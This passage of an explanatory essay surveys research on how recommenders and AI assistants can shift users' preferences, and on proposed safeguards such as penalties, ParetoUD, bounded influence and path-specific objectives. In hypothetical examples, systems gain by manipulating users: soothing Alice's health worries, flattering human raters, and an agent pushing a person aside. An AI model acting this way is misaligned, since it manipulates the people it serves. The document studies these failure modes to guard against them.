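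The penalized recommender was bound to score better on the measures it was trained on. The results show that training can reduce this kind of shift, but they don't show whether users were better off.

These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company could hardly train an unsafe recommender on real people, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the model they had learned from the records. The penalty still worked, with scores of 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences. The learned model ranked the penalized recommender higher, but it overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total over all three measures, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The method may therefore be more reliable for choosing the safer of two recommenders than for deciding whether either is safe.

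Several of the method's assumptions would be hard to meet on a real platform. It needs a known choice model, the rule that links preferences to choices. The method still worked when Carroll and colleagues gave it a somewhat inaccurate rule, and poor predictions of people's choices helped show that the rule was wrong. Real people may also change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones. Barlacchi and colleagues note that the assumptions behind simulations in general may limit how far their results apply elsewhere. The method also needs records from varied recommenders, because a model trained on data from only one kind of feed has little basis for predicting how people would respond to another.

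The "natural" baseline is the most debatable assumption. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how people's preferences would develop if they could consider all the available content for themselves. A random feed is a crude substitute, because it can influence people too. The penalty is also deliberately cautious and can apply to a welcome change, such as a listener learning to enjoy jazz.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

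The penalized objective hedges among a person's current, initial and natural preferences. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues asked whether any single choice of preferences would work better. They compared eight objectives in the model where a system's actions can change the person who judges them. Their examples assume the designer already knows how people judge things and how they will change, so the failures below don't come from a lack of data.

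| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that course, and can still push them off it |
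| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter the course of their preferences | Often leaves the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next response | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to decide what is correct, and can still push people away from it |
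| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could produce | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training AI assistants on human feedback to the final-reward objective. People rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### Initial preferences and the unhappy poet

Judging a system by what people wanted at the start doesn't always stop it from gaining by changing them. In the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, this standard works well if Bob starts out disliking them, because the system then leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, then by this standard it should keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest by chance, the best-scoring action would be to draw him back in.

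This is lock-in, and asking Bob again may not end it, because he will say he wants more of the same as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot. A user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start could get a chatbot that encourages them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Serving initial preferences can also change a person in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 work, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would keep encouraging him to write, because its actions are still scored against his original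 ambition.

It isn't obvious that the unhappy poet should overrule his younger self. People make sacrifices for their ambitions, and some ambitions don't depend on enjoying the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves much like a group whose preferences have to be combined. But someone must still decide how much each self counts. If young Derek values each year as a poet at +10 and the older Derek values it at −10, the values cancel out under equal weights, and otherwise the self with more weight prevails.

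An AI system makes it harder to decide how much each of a person's earlier and later selves should count, because its actions affect which later selves come to exist. If each self counted in proportion to how long it lasted, a system could gain by changing people early, because the new self would then last longer than the original and count for more.

### Changes that every version of a person would accept

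Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow helpful influence without picking a favourite self. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Here θ is a possible state of mind, and EU_θ is the total reward that a person in that state would expect from the policy. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another.

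For example, a music app might be able to turn a beginner into a jazz fan. Suppose the beginner and the fan they would become both give doing nothing a score of 10. A gentle introduction to jazz passes because the beginner scores it 12 and the fan scores it 20. An intensive course fails because the beginner scores it 9, even though the fan scores it 50.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because the original Bob objects to seeing any conspiracy theory. Only inaction passes for Diana and her AI trainer too, because she hates the first nudge to exercise.

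The rule also gives a veto to versions of the person who may never exist. If a system could turn someone into an extremist, the extremist's objections count even when the system follows a policy that would never do so. A more persuasive system can produce more versions of a person, so fewer actions may satisfy them all.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this standard would probably often lead to inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard is very cautious, but suggest that if only inaction meets it, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They also point out that people help their friends in acceptable ways without a complete theory of changing selves, and hope that AI systems can too.

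### Preferences about one's own preferences

People often have views about what they like. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and be ashamed of it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call these views meta-preferences and argue that designers need to learn them to tell welcome influence from manipulation. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably welcome a feed that changed this taste. Under a penalty based on a random feed, the same change would count as suspect.

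People may also care how a change happens. A viewer might be happy to develop a taste for opera by learning about it, but object if an app produced the same taste by exploiting their boredom. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people about its likely effects, as film ratings do about a film's content, and ask for consent. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could say whether that was right.

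This proposal addresses a weakness in the other methods, because the same shift can be good for one person and bad for another. But to ask for consent, a system would have to predict how its recommendations will change someone, an ability that remains unproven outside simulations. Ashton and Franklin did not test their proposal, and they acknowledge that a recommender could also try to change people's meta-preferences. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, which would make them harder to change but not impossible.

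### Limits on the size and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people, and propose limiting how much. Their "bounded influence" rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline chosen to suit the purpose. For an entertainment feed, the baseline might be minimal intervention, while for an educational system it might be a human tutor. If gap(t) is the distance between the two sets of preferences at step t, the rule requires

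gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for total influence, and δ is a cap that Kanwal and Tran intend as a speed limit.

As written, the cap limits how far people move from the baseline, not how fast. Suppose a viewer's liking for baking would stay at 0.5 under the baseline, the budget B is 1 and the cap δ is 0.1. A feed that raises the liking to 0.6 in the first week and holds it there for ten weeks stays within both limits. A feed that raises it by 0.02 a week exceeds the cap in week six and the budget in week ten, even though it moves the viewer more slowly. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to how much the distance from the baseline changes from one week to the next.

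The rule also compares average outcomes. If a feed were equally likely to drive someone to either of two opposite extremes, the average could still match the baseline, and the gap would be zero. Designers would need to compare the full range of possible outcomes to catch this.

Kanwal and Tran add four requirements. A system shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, or worsen factual errors that affect what they want. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. People should also endorse the result when they look back. That endorsement is weak protection by itself, because Bob the conspiracy theorist might endorse everything that happened to him. The other requirements could help, especially the one about factual errors. But the proposal includes no experiment, and it leaves designers to choose the budget, the cap, the baseline and the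 measure of distance.

### When influence is the purpose

Some systems exist to change people. A maths tutor that leaves a pupil as bored by maths as before has partly failed, and people go to therapy because they want to think or feel differently. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build such systems. Kanwal and Tran add that what would happen without intervention can be the wrong baseline when someone's existing course involves addiction or violence.

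Knowing what a system is for helps a designer judge its influence on users. An AI tutor is meant to affect a pupil's interest in maths, but not the pupil's politics. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with anxiety hasn't agreed to become attached to the chatbot.

Even an explicit request may not settle which preferences count. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. Following either request might be right, depending on whether she has changed her mind or is just hungry. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might take the easier route of soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minds eating badly.

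### Removing the reward for changing people

Designers can also reduce a system's incentive to change people without deciding what people ought to want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose marking some things, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what the system should do with them and easy to do harm by manipulating them. The system then gets credit for the effects of its actions, except those it produces by changing something delicate.

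In a toy example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice-cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as "delicate" and calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing now gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent still takes the short route, because the rule removes the incentive to cause the fall but doesn't stop the agent from responding to it.

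Designers can score a recommender's suggestions as if the user's preferences had stayed the same or had developed under some default feed. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

However, the drift continued, and some remained even when the recommendations were random. The method removes an incentive to influence people, but a system can still influence them by accident, so the method makes it safe only if accidental influence is harmless. The method addresses the system's effect on users, and its main drawback is that it requires a good model of how they change. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure how much of the reward came through changed preferences.

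### Exploration

Recommenders can show people things they might not like. This mainly improves the half of the feedback loop in which the system learns from its users. It often lowers engagement somewhat at first, and ordinary tests tend not to detect the later benefits.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured those benefits on a large short-video platform. They reserved some places in the feed for new and little-seen videos. To limit interference between the test groups, they divided the videos as well as the users among them. Videos were no longer eligible for the reserved places after a certain number of positive reactions. With exploration, 119% more videos went on to earn over 100 further positive reactions within a week, and 54% more earned 10 million within three months.

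In a separate four-week test, removing random parts of the catalogue reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time. Su and colleagues also tested a ranking method that sometimes favoured videos whose appeal was uncertain. Over six weeks, it increased the number of satisfied users and raised the number of topics each person responded to by 1.25%. "Satisfied" here depends on a model's predictions of survey answers, and none of the tests measured whether people's tastes changed.

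Some people may want more exploration than others. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), users could switch it on or off. When users had a short viewing history, up to 62.3% of comparisons favoured leaving it off, but with a longer history, up to 72.7% favoured turning it on. A language model made these judgements, so they are only a rough guide to what people would choose.

### Asking people what they want

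Surveys can reveal when people watch things they don't value. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Judged against the answers, the company's earlier rules for identifying interests were right only 48.3% of the time. Meta now trains a model on the answers, and PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports better matching and retention.

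*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public documents and a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual items. Few people answer these surveys, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. The wording of a question can also change the answers considerably.

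Even a small survey can be a useful check on engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests testing whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction. If they don't, the platform should rely less on engagement.

These surveys give the system better evidence about its users, but they mostly ask about present preferences. If a feed has made someone fond of baking, they will truthfully say that the next baking video matches their interests. To detect that the feed changed users' preferences, designers would still need a comparison group with a different feed.

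### User controls

Controls such as "show me less of this" let people influence the system directly and could help them act on their meta-preferences. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them.

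Default settings matter far more. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn this setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. It is hard to say which figure is closer to what people want. The EU's requirement that large platforms offer a recommender without profiling may therefore affect few people unless companies make the option prominent.

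Controls can still help people who never use them. Facebook trained a model on signals such as users closing a post, then used it to rank posts for others. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But organized groups can abuse such signals, for example by reporting posts they disagree with, so platforms have to limit how much each person's reports count.

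### Long-term holdout groups

A company can measure its system's effect on users by keeping a random group of them on an older version for months or years. The results can reverse with time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which Facebook removed some quality rules from a group's feed, including rules against clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube reduced its promotion of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a group without the change.

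A company that relied on the early results would have made the wrong decision in both cases, even by its own commercial standards. Luo and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the sleep reminders that increased late-night viewing. They argue that platforms should judge such campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system, because the recommender also learns from how people respond to them.

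A holdout requires some people to go without improvements, or put up with a worse feed, for a long time. It also needs to be very large to detect changes in attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Most holdouts measure only use, so a company would also have to ask both groups what they like and what they wish they liked.
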